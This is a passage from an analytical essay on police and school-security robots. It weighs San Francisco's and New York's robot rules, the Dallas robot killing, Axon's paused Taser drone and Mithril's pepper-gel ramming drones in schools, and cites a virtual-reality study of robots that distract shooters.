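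The ban took effect on 22 January 2023 as part of the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* (2023), and it was still on the department's policy page in May 2026. Peskin's original sentence would have prohibited all force, but the final text prohibits only deadly force and lists "criminal apprehensions" among the permitted uses of robots. It does not clearly prevent a robot from pinning or spraying a suspect. The department could even argue that an explosive charge meant to disorient someone is intermediate force, which the ban does not cover, although the board plainly meant to prohibit that use.

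The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records seven robot uses in 2025, all involving small throwable robots that helped officers locate suspects, and no injuries. Officers took the larger robots out of the station only for training.

### Whether a robot can afford to wait

The best argument for police robots that use force is that a robot has no life to protect, so its operator doesn't have to shoot out of fear. The operator can look again at what a suspect is holding, move the robot closer, or first try a gentler tool that may fail. If the operator guesses wrong, the police lose a machine. San Francisco paid about $268,000 for a robot of the type used in Dallas. That is a lot of money for a police department, but avoiding a mistaken killing is worth the loss.

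This reasoning both supports and limits lethal force. Jenkins argues that police can still justify killing to protect a hostage or another third party, but that the justification is weaker, and may disappear, when only the robot is threatened.

Because the operator can wait at a safe distance, it is harder to claim that killing a suspect was necessary. If a man with a rifle is alone in a storeroom and every officer is behind a thick wall, he can't hurt anyone until someone goes in. With a robot available, nobody has to, and the police can keep him there for two days if they must. If a wounded cashier is in the storeroom with him, she may bleed to death while the police wait, and the case for force becomes strong again. The two situations differ in who the man can hurt in the next few minutes. The danger to officers storming the room largely no longer justifies force, since they don't have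 to storm it.

Robots are also slow to arrive, which limits their use in the first minutes of an attack. San Francisco police cited the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas as a reason for wanting lethal robots. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate*, questioning made it clear that such robots would not have been a safe or effective response there. The gunman fired from a high hotel room for about ten minutes, which is hardly enough time to fetch a robot, equip it and drive it to his door. By the time a robot is ready, the attack has usually ended or become a siege, the kind of emergency in which police can most often wait.

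The Dallas attack had become a siege by the time police sent in the robot. Johnson had killed five people and was still armed, so lethal force was not out of proportion to the threat. Whether it was necessary is an open question. Brown compared using the robot with a gunfight that might kill more officers, and the robot was clearly the better of those two options. But police could also have pulled officers back behind cover and kept waiting, perhaps using tear gas.

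Waiting was also risky. Johnson fired during the standoff, and officers who surround a gunman are exposed even if they never charge him. Brown also said at the time that Johnson had told negotiators he had planted bombs. Searches found none, but the police could not have known that during the night. If they had good reason to believe he could set off a bomb from where he was, waiting might have killed people elsewhere in the city.

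Whether the killing was necessary therefore depends on details such as where Johnson could aim, whether officers could have withdrawn, and what he said in his last conversation with the negotiators. The withheld transcripts and ballistic reports are the most likely sources. Without those details, the killing looks proportionate, but its necessity is unproven. Later in 2016, the ACLU similarly wrote that the details were still unclear and that killing by remote control might be appropriate in certain extraordinary situations.

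Dallas is a poor example of how a robot, having no life to lose, can wait before using force. The police used the robot to keep officers out of danger, but not to buy time or try something milder. A reader who replied to an essay on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, observed that a robot able to deliver a lethal attack can usually deliver tear gas or a flash-bang grenade too. The robot's lack of a life to lose is therefore a much better reason to send a camera, a loudspeaker or perhaps gas than to send explosives. Once explosives are detonated, police also can't stop the attack if a man drops his gun, as an officer firing a rifle can.

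### The ACLU's objections and the evidence for them

The ACLU's chief objection is that police will use force more often when it is easy to use and carries no risk for the operator, including in cases where they would otherwise have talked or waited. It pointed out that situations like Dallas are far rarer than everyday encounters. In 2016 the ACLU called overuse a risk but accepted rare lethal use. By December 2022 the ACLU's Stanley called overuse inevitable and wanted a ban on any force by police robots, even pushing or nudging. Other critics have asked for a moratorium.

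The record so far does not support calling the use of lethal force by police robots "inevitable". The Pentagon had distributed nearly 500 bomb-disposal robots to American police by 2014, according to The New Republic, so many departments had the hardware. Yet in 2022 Stanley described Dallas as the only time a robot had been used for deadly force in the United States. Criminologist Michael White, quoted in *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022), points out that police departments have turned down deadlier equipment before, such as explosive devices that companies designed for ending sieges.

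Public resistance may explain part of that restraint. Oakland's police wanted to arm robots with shotguns, but gave up the idea after opposition and settled for pepper spray. Without such resistance, police might use force by robot more often. The low count is evidence that owning robots did not automatically lead to overuse, but we can't predict from it what would happen if a city gave standing permission.

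The prediction is more plausible for less-lethal weapons, and the ACLU thought so too, because police see less at stake when they use them. San Francisco's figures for 2025 suggest how much more often police use such weapons than lethal force. Officers fired foam projectiles 38 times and used flash-bangs 31 times, while the same report lists one fatal shooting with a tactical rifle. If a robot could carry the foam launcher, its use could grow in incidents like these. The department's drones also show how quickly a convenient machine can become routine, although filming is different from using force. Officers deployed them about 1,122 times between January and August 2025, including training flights, compared with seven uses of ground robots in the whole year.

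Psychological experiments offer only weak evidence that distance makes people more willing to kill. The essay on Duck of Minerva cites the psychologist Joshua Greene's trolley problem experiments, which asked people whether they would kill one person to save five from a runaway trolley. Thirty-one percent said yes when they had to push the victim off a bridge by hand, 59 percent when they could use a switch, and 63 percent when the switch was at a distance. The essay concludes that people are about twice as willing to kill remotely, but most of the increase comes from replacing the push with a switch, and distance adds only four points. A police officer with a gun already kills by pulling a trigger, so the difference between the two switch results is probably more relevant to robots. The participants were also answering a hypothetical question about an innocent victim and were in no danger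 themselves.

The usual answer to the overuse objection is to reserve the decision for senior officers, as San Francisco's rule would have done. The American Friends Service Committee, in an account published by the ACLU of Northern California, calls this a perfunctory check because it determines who in the police may authorise a killing but not whether anyone should. Dallas supports this criticism to some extent, since the chief made the decision himself and San Francisco's requirement would have changed nothing there. Senior approval can prevent a junior officer from acting rashly, but it doesn't provide an independent view. A duty to publish each use and the reasons for it would do more, since outsiders could then compare the number of incidents with and without robots.

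If police did overuse robots, it would probably harm Black people disproportionately. The same account reports that between 2013 and 2021 San Francisco police were 9.7 times more likely to kill Black people than white people. The claim that robots would worsen this measured disparity is a prediction, and it depends on the prediction of overuse.

The ACLU's best-supported objection is that cameras give operators poor awareness of the scene. An operator lacks the all-round view and the other senses of someone in the room. New York's police department acknowledges in its policy on tactical robots, *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), that these machines often have restricted camera angles, bad lighting and trouble transmitting video. It bought newer models partly to reduce these problems. But the fair comparison is with an officer looking round a corner under fire, who also sees little. Cameras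 can prevent mistaken force as well as cause it. The drone operator in Chula Vista who recognised a supposed gun as a lighter saw more than the caller on the ground. An operator who can't see clearly can also usually wait.

The last objection is that the radio link can fail or be hacked. Signal loss is an ordinary problem, and the NYPD lists it among the reasons a robot may fall over. The ACLU reasonably inferred that police robots could be hacked, though its evidence came from attacks on drones, cars and medical devices. The NYPD relies on encryption, passwords and an operator who stays at the scene. A weapon that needs a live command stays idle when the signal drops. This is acceptable in most cases, but not when a robot carrying explosives stops beside a suspect and the police can no longer move it.

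### Robots that take the place of force

On 18 June 2026, sheriff's deputies in Sacramento County, California, surrounded a house while looking for a man wanted for breaking parole. Someone had reportedly seen him with a gun, and he did not answer negotiators. A drone found him in a corner of the garage with a knife in one hand and the other hidden under his body, according to CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff*. He was alive but unresponsive, and the deputies could not tell from the video whether he was incapacitated or waiting to attack.

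The pilot hung a magnet from a drone, flew it to the man's hand and pulled the knife away. According to NBC Palm Springs (2026), this showed that he was in an altered state of consciousness and was not setting an ambush. The deputies then sent in a robotic dog to clear debris, followed by a live police dog, which gave him a minor bite. He was treated and then booked into jail.

This case fits the argument for patience much better than Dallas does. It would have been too dangerous to send an officer to take a knife from the hand of a man who might be pretending to be unconscious, but a drone could do it because the worst he could do was break the drone. The case also shows that an operator does not always have to resolve his uncertainty before acting, since the deputies didn't know whether the man was dangerous but found a step that was safe either way.

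The sheriff's office promoted the disarming as a "nationwide first" and set the video to the theme of *Mission: Impossible*. Ars Technica covered it under a more skeptical headline, *Police tout using drone to disarm incapacitated person in "nationwide first"* (2026). A man who is awake can hold on to his knife or swat the drone away, so the method may work mainly on people who can't resist. The claim to be first can be true only for drones, because deputies in Los Angeles County disarmed a barricaded man with a ground robot in 2016.

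*California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* describes the outcome as free of any use of force, but a police dog bit the suspect, which is force by any ordinary definition. Using the drone avoided one confrontation, but the deputies then used the dog on a man who was apparently barely conscious. They may have had a reason, because they were still worried about the gun and could not see his other hand. Still, any count of how much force robots replace should include the whole operation, not only the part with the drone.

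Talking is a more common substitute. A robot with a loudspeaker and microphone lets a negotiator speak with someone behind a door without anyone standing in front of the door. Har and Lauer report that American police have used robots over the past decade to communicate with barricaded suspects, and Stanley mentions that robots have delivered food during sieges. Stanley also warns that such uses spread once a department owns the robot. Police in Honolulu, for example, used a robot dog to scout homeless encampments.

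The NYPD tries to prevent this spread with a policy, dated 4 February 2026, that lists what officers may and may not do. It covers Digidog, a 70-pound four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, and two smaller tracked robots called PackBot and Avatar. A trained operator must stay at the scene and control the robot remotely throughout. A supervisor from one of two specialist units decides whether a robot is appropriate.

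Officers may use the robots for search and rescue, gathering evidence in places officers can't reach, hazardous materials, counterterrorism, and incidents with hostages or barricaded suspects. They may also speak with people through the robots. They may not use them for surveillance, routine patrol, traffic enforcement, crowd control, or "immobilizing a vehicle or suspect". The policy also prohibits facial recognition, weapons, and any use of a robot or its attachments to cause harm intentionally.

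The New York rules go further than San Francisco's ban, which doesn't cover less-lethal force or restraint. A Digidog may not hold a man down, even gently. It probably may take a knife from an unconscious man's hand, since the robots' arms are meant for moving objects from a safe distance, but the policy doesn't address this. The policy also doesn't clearly cover a case like Dallas, because it applies to tactical robots and the Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot.

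The two cities' limits also differ in how easily the police can loosen them. San Francisco's ban is part of an ordinance, so the police need the elected board to change it. New York's limit is in a document that the police department wrote about its own equipment, and the department can add uses by publishing an addendum.

The NYPD also keeps no recordings of what its robots see or hear. This protects the privacy of people whose homes they enter, and the ACLU has long worried about robots gathering video on private property. But the department's logs, which list the time, place, purpose and operator of each deployment, aren't enough to judge what a robot did. If a suspect later claims that the robot crushed his hand behind a closed door, there will be no video from the robot to check.

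## Drones meant to stop school shooters

Police robots would usually arrive too late to stop a mass shooting, and two American companies have tried to remove this delay by keeping small drones inside the building. Axon announced a drone armed with a Taser in June 2022 and paused the project within days. Mithril Defense built drones that spray pepper gel and ram people, and a Florida high school has had them in service since autumn 2026. The case for letting a robot use force is strong when a gunman is already shooting at children, because more of them may die if the operator waits. But the drones could also hurt the people they are meant to protect, because they have to fly through crowded corridors.

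### Axon's Taser drone

In May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. Soon afterwards Axon, which makes police body cameras and Tasers, said it had begun developing a drone to stop such attacks. The drone would carry a miniature Taser, a weapon that fires electrified darts, and a remote pilot would use it to incapacitate a shooter within 60 seconds. Software would help aim, but an authorised human operator would make every decision to use force. According to *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone*, Axon based the design on its existing surveillance drone, and its chief executive, Rick Smith, estimated that 50 to 100 of the new drones would cost as much as one armed guard.

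Smith also proposed "Three Laws of First Responder Robotics", a name that recalls the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws for robots. Axon's laws apply to operators and the agencies they work for, rather than to the machine itself as Asimov's do.

- Humans own the decisions. An operator whose identity the system has checked controls the robot and accepts legal and moral responsibility for any decision that affects a person.
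- Drones should save lives, not take them. An operator who is in no immediate danger must de-escalate whenever possible and use the least force necessary, and never deadly force.
- Agencies provide oversight. They publish in advance the circumstances in which they will use robots, record every use of force with video, audio and operating data, and have a committee review it.

The first law is weaker than it looks. An operator can agree to bear legal responsibility, but courts decide who is liable, and they can also hold his employer or the manufacturer liable. The second law requires the operator to be patient, based on the argument that someone operating a robot can wait. The third goes beyond the practice of New York's police, who keep no video from their robots.

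Axon's own AI Ethics Board opposed the idea. It had spent more than a year on a narrower plan for police, called Project ION. A few weeks before the announcement, the board voted 8 to 4 against even a pilot, and it was concerned about armed drones in over-policed communities of colour, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Members told The Markup that they had never considered mass shootings and that Axon announced the school drone without consulting them (*Axon's ethics board resigned over taser armed drones*, 2023). Nine of the 12 or 13 members (accounts differ) resigned, saying they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner", according to TweakTown's *Taser-equipped drone development on hold, ethics board members resign*.

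The board's vote covered police drones but not drones in schools. The resignations are more relevant to Axon's third law, because the company had promised rigorous oversight of its customers while bypassing the oversight it already had from the board.

Smith said he was "pausing" the drone. Some accounts say that Axon cancelled it, but later events fit Smith's description better. The Record reported the following year that Axon was still pursuing Taser drones and that Smith had announced partnerships with several drone companies. In November 2026, Axon said it would invest another $1.2 billion in Skydio, which makes camera drones for police, and raise its stake to about 37 percent, according to CNA's *Axon invests $1.2 billion more in drone maker Skydio* (2026). Police in Howard County, Maryland, are buying Skydio drones and hand-held Tasers from Axon as separate products.

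A company that sells both could probably combine them quickly if it changed its mind. EFF worries about this because Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, has said he was wrong to suggest that Skydio would stop the military from arming its drones. Bry was asked about soldiers, not police, but EFF has a point that company policy, more than any law, currently keeps weapons off most American police drones.

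### An alert at Deltona High School

Mithril Defense, based in Austin, Texas, calls its system Campus Guardian Angel. Justin Marston, the chief executive, founded the company in 2023 with Bill King, a retired Navy SEAL. Marston also cites Uvalde as his reason, and he took the idea from the small drones that Ukrainian and Russian soldiers use against each other. The first school to try the system is Deltona High School, north of Orlando (Roebuck, *Could drones stop a school shooter?*, 2026). It has about 1,700 students and planned to install 39 drones (Blad, *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, 2026). Each drone is about the size of a pizza and weighs about two pounds.

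An alert is meant to go like this:

1. A member of staff reports an imminent threat to life with a panic button or a phone app.
2. The alert reaches a control room in Austin, about a thousand miles away. Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describes the roles there. One person picks the best views from the school's cameras, a "threat tracker" follows the armed person, and four liaisons talk to teachers and police. A tactical commander, usually with experience of hostage rescue, is in charge.
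3. Drones leave armoured boxes near the ceiling in waves of three. The pilots steer by onboard cameras and a 3D map of the school, which Mithril builds with the software behind the video game Fortnite, according to DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026).
4. If the person has a gun but isn't shooting, the operators talk to them over a two-way radio on the drone and try to persuade them to put it down.
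5. The pilots use a siren and strobe lights to disorient an attacker, and pepper gel to make it hard to see and breathe.
6. As a last resort, a drone rams the attacker at up to 60 miles an hour.
7. The drones keep going until the attacker surrenders. If he shuts himself in a room that they can't enter, they guard the outside until police arrive.

Pilots don't always follow these steps in order. Mithril's director of tactical operations told Geo News, for *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026), that if someone is already shooting people, the pilots go straight to ramming or gel. So in the attacks Mithril built the system for, the "last resort" may be the first thing the pilots do. That isn't necessarily wrong, since the principle of necessity doesn't require them to try a siren first when someone is killing children.

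Mithril aims to respond within 5 seconds, reach the shooter within 15 and incapacitate him within 60. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* gives the drones' top speed in hallways as 50 miles an hour. At that speed, a drone could cover 220 metres in the ten seconds between the first two targets. Finding the shooter is likely to take longer than flying to him. Michael Dorn, a school-safety consultant whom Blad interviewed, points out that several teachers often press their buttons at once and that gunmen move quickly, so the attacker may already be in another part of the building.

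The response times are also measured from the alert rather than the first shot. Marston says most of the shooting happens in the first 120 seconds. If a teacher needs 40 seconds to understand what is happening, find cover and press the button, a team that meets all its targets reaches the gunman 55 seconds after the first shot and stops him after 100. It would still save lives, but fewer than if it reached him within 15 seconds of the first shot.

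Reports disagree about what sets the system off. Marston said in an NPR interview, republished by Central Florida Public Media as *3 states are testing out drones* (2026), that the drones launch only when a staff member reports a threat. DroneXL says that an AI camera that detects a weapon can also trigger them. King says AI does not operate the drones, which could be true in both versions, because software might raise the alarm while people fly the drones. But if cameras can trigger the system, a false detection would start the response without any teacher having seen a gun, so schools should find out which version they are buying.

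Accounts also conflict on whether the drones fire projectiles, which matters because a hard pellet can destroy an eye. In 2025, The Droning Company's *Drones may stop school shootings* described a modified paintball gun that fired pepper rounds. In 2026, Blad mentioned pepper balls and Hartman's *Photos* described "powdered bullets", but Geo News reported that the drones fire no projectiles. Mithril may have replaced the pellet gun with gel while older descriptions kept circulating. Yona's *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster?* mentions claims that Mithril discussed pellet guns and Tasers but that the school refused them as too dangerous.

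Most reports say that the drones can break windows with a metal lance. Blad, citing the company's website, adds that the lance doesn't work on windows coated with ballistic film and that the drones can't fly through closed doors. Both limits matter in a school that has prepared for an attack, because schools buy ballistic film to keep gunmen out, and teachers close and lock their doors in a lockdown.

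The drones should therefore work best against a gunman in a corridor and worst against one who has shut himself in a classroom with students. In the Uvalde attack, which inspired the system, the gunman spent most of the time shut in with students, and police waited over an hour before entering the classroom. Drones might have reached him sooner through an outside window, or in the corridor before he went in. Once he had closed the door, drones in the corridor could have done little more than watch it. Education experts told The Washington Times (2025) that shooters might barricade themselves in rooms with children to keep the drones out. Drones that chased a gunman from an empty corridor into a full classroom would make the attack worse.

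### The force of a ramming drone

A two-pound drone has a mass of 0.907 kilograms, and 60 miles an hour is 26.8 metres a second, so a ramming drone has a kinetic energy of

½ × 0.907 × 26.8² ≈ 326 joules

The table compares it with two kinds of blunt-impact police ammunition, using typical figures for each. The last column gives momentum (mass times speed), which indicates how hard an object shoves the person it hits.

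| Object | Mass (kg) | Speed (m/s) | Energy (J) | Momentum (kg·m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at full hallway speed | 0.907 | 22.4 | 227 | 20 |
| Drone ramming at 60 mph | 0.907 | 26.8 | 326 | 24 |
| Beanbag round from a shotgun | 0.040 | 85 | 145 | 3.4 |
| British police baton round | 0.098 | 72 | 254 | 7.1 |

The limit for a brief contact between a factory robot and a worker's chest works out at about 1.6 joules, and the ramming drone carries roughly 200 times as much energy. The comparison overstates the blow because the drone's plastic frame bends and breaks, the drone may bounce off or strike at an angle, and some of the energy pushes the person backwards. But even if only a tenth of the energy went into the chest, that would be about 20 times the limit. By the formula that factories use, a drone of this weight would have to slow to about 1.9 metres a second, a brisk walking pace,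 to stay within the limit.

The formula can't predict the injury at full speed. For a 60-mile-an-hour impact, it gives a chest compression of 16 centimetres, which nobody could survive, but the drone would break before compressing the chest that far. Because the factory limit is a pain limit, exceeding it many times over doesn't necessarily mean broken bones.

Police ammunition is a better guide, because its makers design it to hurt people but usually not kill them. The drone carries more energy than either round and over three times the momentum of the heavier one. Hartman reports that a drone can knock a punching dummy to the ground. A wide plastic frame should spread the blow over more skin than a baton round does, but a metal lance at the front would concentrate the blow on a point. Mithril should publish what happens when the lance hits a person-shaped target as well as a window.

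British police aim baton rounds at the lower body because hits to the head or chest can kill. A pilot ramming someone with a drone has less control in the last moment. Even with no delay on the video link, a person needs about a fifth of a second to react, and in that time the drone travels more than five metres. The pilot therefore cannot avoid a child who steps out of a doorway closer than that.

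This amount of force is easy to justify against the gunman, because police may shoot someone who is killing people, and a broken rib is a much smaller harm. The energy matters because the drone might hit other people, including some smaller than the adults for whom ISO set its chest limit. Yona gives the drone's weight as six pounds, which would triple the energy. Geo News reports a different weight, and a school could find out which is right by weighing the drone.

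Another company, Brecourt Solutions, is developing a drone meant to disable the gun without harming the person holding it. The drone flies into the gun and releases tiny rare-earth magnets to jam its moving parts. Founder Jeff Ross, also a former Navy SEAL, says tests have worked on pistols, AR-type rifles and shotguns, but according to Centrum.cz's *Dron, který dokáže zneškodnit střelce?* (2026), nobody has independently verified them. The company hopes to sell the device by the end of 2027.

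Targeting the gun, if it works, would meet the necessity test better than ramming, since it could end the attack with little injury to anyone. But a gun in a moving hand is a far smaller target than a person's body, and each miss leaves the gunman free to keep firing. The drone weighs about 1.3 kilograms, so it could still hurt someone if it missed the gun at high speed.

### Private pilots and the authority to use force

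Human pilots remotely control every Campus Guardian Angel drone. Unusually, they work for a private company, and some are drone racers as young as 18, according to DroneXL. But Marston says a commander with at least ten years of hostage-rescue experience directs them.

DroneXL reports that the company defers to police in most cases but reserves the right to act on its own during an attack. According to Roebuck, it will ask officers for permission but won't wait for an answer in an emergency. This policy makes sense because a requirement to wait would have been useless at Uvalde, where the police were holding back. Waiting would also delay the drones, and their speed is the reason to keep them in a school.

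When a gunman is firing, the pilots have most of the authority they need, because they can rely on the same right to defend others that a private guard has. Their authority is more doubtful when the emergency is less clear.

In *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), Marston says the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight but could intervene if a student pulled a knife. If the student is about to stab someone, the defence of others justifies the pilot's use of force. If he pulls the knife, backs away and holds it at his side, it probably doesn't, and a teacher or police officer who can talk to him should decide what to do. The same goes for a gunman who has dropped his weapon and is lying on the floor. A private pilot who keeps spraying him to keep him down is no longer defending anyone.

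Ideally, the sheriff and the school board would agree in writing beforehand on a narrow condition for using force, such as a person shooting or about to shoot at people. Mithril could act alone in that case but would need a police officer's permission to use force in any other. This resembles the standing permission in a patient's care plan, and it's easier to defend here because gunfire is easier to recognise than mental capacity. Florida's and Georgia's legislatures have approved money for the drones, but that doesn't establish when a pilot may hit a student.

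The licensing rules are also unclear. In April 2025, Marston acknowledged open questions about liability, when the company would use its weapons, and who would take responsibility for using them, as Magill reports in *Pepper Spray Drones in Schools* (2025). He mentioned licensing rules for private guards and said that some of his staff had been sworn police officers, but former officers have no more power to arrest than anyone else. The pilots also work from Texas, and a Texas licence may not be valid in Florida or Georgia, where their drones could injure someone.

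Federal law does little to fill the gap. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates the national airspace, which doesn't include the inside of a school. A 2018 law prohibits arming drones with a "dangerous weapon", meaning anything readily capable of causing death or serious injury. Marston says pepper spray and flash-bang grenades fall outside this definition. But the drone itself could count as a dangerous weapon if Mithril flew it outdoors, because it weighs two pounds and can fly at someone's head at 60 miles an hour.

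If a drone injures the wrong student, her parents could sue the company, the pilot or the school. Yona explains that to win against the school, they would have to prove that its negligence caused the injury, and that nobody knows whether schools would have the kind of immunity that protects police. The U.S. Supreme Court refused that immunity to guards at a privately run prison in 1997, which suggests that Mithril's pilots may not have it either. Yona also considers a student who is shot at a school without drones and argues that the school should have bought them. That claim looks weak while nobody has shown that the drones work, but it would become stronger if more schools adopted them.

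### False alarms and armed officers

People used Florida's mobile panic-button system 54,000 times but rarely for safety threats, according to WUSF's *Seminole County school tests wearable panic button for campus emergencies* (2026). The system can sort alerts, so many never need to reach a drone pilot. At the Seminole County school, three clicks on a badge call for medical help and eight clicks lock the school down. Requiring eight clicks prevents accidental lockdowns, but it also means a teacher has to count clicks while frightened.

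Even careful control room staff would face mostly false alarms. Suppose a state puts drones in 4,000 schools, two of which have a shooting in a given year, and each school has a mistaken lockdown alert every other year. The control room would receive 2,000 false alerts and two real ones that year. If its staff check the cameras and correctly dismiss 99 percent of the false alerts, they would still launch drones 20 times when there is no gunman. Most of those flights would hurt nobody, since the pilots would find no one to attack, but on a few they could see someone who looks like a gunman and attack that person.

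Curtis Lavarello, a school-security consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a pilot might hit a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the shooter, especially after a false alarm. The first armed person in the corridor may well be an officer, possibly out of uniform. It could also be a school employee, because Florida lets trained staff carry guns. Either could look like an attacker on video from a fast drone, because both would be holding a gun and moving towards a classroom. If the pilot then fired pepper gel, it would blind someone who could have stopped a real gunman.

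The officer may also misread the drone. He hears a siren and sees strobe lights and something flying at him at 50 miles an hour, possibly operated by a company he has never trained with. If he fires at it, the bullet continues down the corridor. EFF raises the same danger with the gunman, who might shoot at a drone and hit people fleeing behind it. But while a gunman is shooting at drones, he isn't aiming at children. Which effect is larger depends on who is behind the drone, which the pilot may not be able to see.

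Mithril partly addresses this problem. One of its pilots is assigned to find the school's police officer, liaisons speak to arriving police, and officers can watch the drones' video and the 3D map on an app. Marston argues that this information makes it less likely that an officer "makes a mistake in the heat of the moment". He's probably right about officers who know the system. Police1's *Can drones help police stop school shooters?* reports that the Volusia County sheriff's office has trained with the pilots at Deltona, including exercises on communication. But a serious shooting draws officers from every agency nearby, and few of them would have an earpiece, the app or any training with the drones.

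A hacker who took control of the drones could cause a worse kind of false alarm. Marston told Straight Arrow that losing control of them would be "catastrophic" and that the company uses several layers of security to prevent it. These layers reduce the risk, but an outside team should try to hack the system before more schools install it.

### Money, schools and evidence

Florida gave $557,000 to the pilot at Deltona and two other high schools, Boyd H. Anderson near Fort Lauderdale and Godby in Tallahassee, and later approved another $564,000. Georgia approved about half a million dollars for five schools but had not yet chosen them in July 2026. In Colorado, John Adams Academy, a charter school, is paying with private funds after the county backed away from providing $200,000 and some parents objected. That makes nine schools, though some were not yet live when Roebuck wrote about Deltona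 in October. Louisiana has since passed a law to fund a pilot in four more. The schedule has slipped at least once. Hartman reported in early 2026 that all three Florida schools would go live by the end of March.

Marston says that the service costs about $20,000 a year for a school of 80,000 square feet, less than a security officer. That matches Blad's figure of 25 cents per square foot for schools that have already bought the hardware, at $15,000 for a box of six drones. Schools that lease everything pay twice that rate. The company also quotes $8 per student per month, or $96 a year. An estimate in The Washington Times is lower, at about $20 per student per year for the drones, compared with $220 for an officer. At $96, the drones would cost less than half as much as an officer, rather than one eleventh. Florida's first grant comes to about $186,000 per school, which would probably pay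 for at least one officer in most districts.

Unlike drones kept in boxes, an officer can also break up a fight, get to know students and hear rumours. Matt Dubnik, a Georgia legislator who supports the pilot, sees the drones mainly as protection for schools that have no officer, and the state plans to test them in schools with and without one. This seems the right comparison, because the drones add much less where a trained officer is already a few corridors away.

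No Campus Guardian Angel drone has ever faced a real shooter, as the company acknowledges. Its evidence comes from about 25 demonstrations and from exercises with police, including one with the FBI and a Texas school district. In January 2026, while students were on winter break, it flew the drones through a high school in Boerne, Texas, with police as participants and actors as casualties. EFF complains that the online demonstrations mostly show drones crashing into stationary mannequins. Marston told Government Technology that waves of drones had overwhelmed even former special forces soldiers. That is better evidence than hitting a mannequin, but an exercise with trained adults who know that drones are coming differs greatly from a shooting in a corridor full of running children.

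Florida plans to count violent incidents at the pilot schools, measure response times and survey parents, students and staff on whether they feel safer. These measures can't show whether the drones stop shooters, because firearm incidents are too rare at any small group of schools. American schools had 233 in 2025, by one count that Geo News cites, and the country has roughly 100,000 public schools. At that rate, nine average schools would have one incident between them about every 50 years. Charles Branas, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, says effectiveness can be tested but somebody needs to fund the research. McClurg's virtual-reality study of robots and school shooters is one of the few controlled attempts to address the question.

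Evaluators could measure other things within months. They could run surprise drills with crowded corridors and several armed role players, including a plain-clothes officer, and count how often the pilots pick the wrong person. They could also time each stage of the response from the first simulated shot. If Mithril published the results, including the failures, schools would learn much more than they could from any survey.

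### Sprinklers and locked doors

Many critics doubt that schools should buy drones at all. Kenneth Trump, a school-security consultant (no relation to the president), says that "schools are not battlefields" and that the best security comes from adults who know the children. In the lawsuits he has worked on as an expert, the complaints often concern human failures in training, procedures and communication rather than broken products. Dorn wants schools to start with measures "far more likely to prevent deaths", such as practising lockdowns and watching poorly supervised hallways. Jaclyn Corin, who survived the 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida, would rather officials prevented gun violence than responded to it, and asks what schools give up when they pay for technology that works only after shooting begins.

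Marston replies that schools should teach children not to start fires, but that he wouldn't send his own children to a school without sprinklers. He's right that schools can have both prevention and emergency response, and no prevention programme will catch every attacker. But the comparison fails because sprinklers have put out real fires for over a century, and the drones have no comparable record. A sprinkler that goes off by mistake soaks a classroom, while a drone could target and ram a student. Corin's question also remains, because a district that spends $186,000 on drones can't spend that money on prevention.

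The strength of her objection depends on what else the money would buy. A school whose outside doors don't lock should fix the locks before it considers drones. A school that already has working locks, trained staff and good supervision may gain more from a faster response than from more of the same measures. Few of the schools offered for Mithril's pilot programs have published enough about their security for outsiders to tell which kind they are.

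Jay Stanley of the ACLU worries that, in the longer term, drones in schools will make police more willing to use force by drone elsewhere. He points to Tasers, which were supposed to replace guns but often became an additional tool and sometimes a punishment. Marston has said that the drones could one day protect any mass gathering, which gives Stanley's concern some support. Protests and football matches would give police many more occasions to use the drones than school shootings do, and far more people would be near the target.

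Unarmed drones would avoid much of this. Two Texas school districts answered Magill for *What Do Texas Schools Think About Armed Drones for Security?* (2025). Neither seemed interested in drones with pepper spray or flash-bangs, but both were considering the rest of the service. Unarmed drones could still find the gunman, speak to him, distract him with light and noise and show police where he is. But they couldn't use the gel or ram him, which would be the best chance of stopping him before police arrive if he ignores the noise.

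## Experiments on robots that defend people

McClurg and Alan Wagner, of Pennsylvania State University, used virtual reality to study whether a robot that a school already owns for another job, such as cleaning, could delay and distract a shooter until police arrive. Volunteers played the shooter while simulated robots got in their way. Nobody has tested a robot against a real school shooter, so this study is the closest thing to a controlled trial.

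### A simulated shooting at Columbine

The volunteers were male students and staff with an average age of 23.5, because nearly all school shooters are male and most are young. Each sat in a swivel chair with a headset on and made walking motions to move through a virtual copy of Columbine High School in Colorado, the site of a 1999 massacre. After a practice session and a tour, he got a virtual handgun and five minutes to shoot as many people as he could. The simulated students and teachers hid or ran once they noticed the attack, and none fought back.

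The school had one wheeled robot on each of its two floors. The researchers assumed that security cameras would supply the shooter's position, and software predicted where he would be five seconds later. An aggressive robot raced to that spot to get in front of him, while a passive one stayed five metres behind. Some robots only moved, others also used a siren and strobe lights, and the most disruptive added a puff of smoke every second. No human approved any of these actions, so the study tested a mild form of autonomous force.

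Thirty volunteers played against each version, and another 30 played without a robot.

| Robot | Average victims | Change from no robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | |
| Aggressive, no siren, lights or smoke | 32.1 | −9% |
| Aggressive, siren and lights | 29.2 | −17% |
| Passive, siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 | −30% |
| Aggressive, siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 | −47% |

The most disruptive robot nearly halved the number of victims. The average was 1.14 standard deviations lower with this robot than without it (Cohen's d = 1.14). Researchers usually call an effect above 0.8 large. If one volunteer were picked at random from each group, the one facing the robot would have shot fewer people about four times in five.

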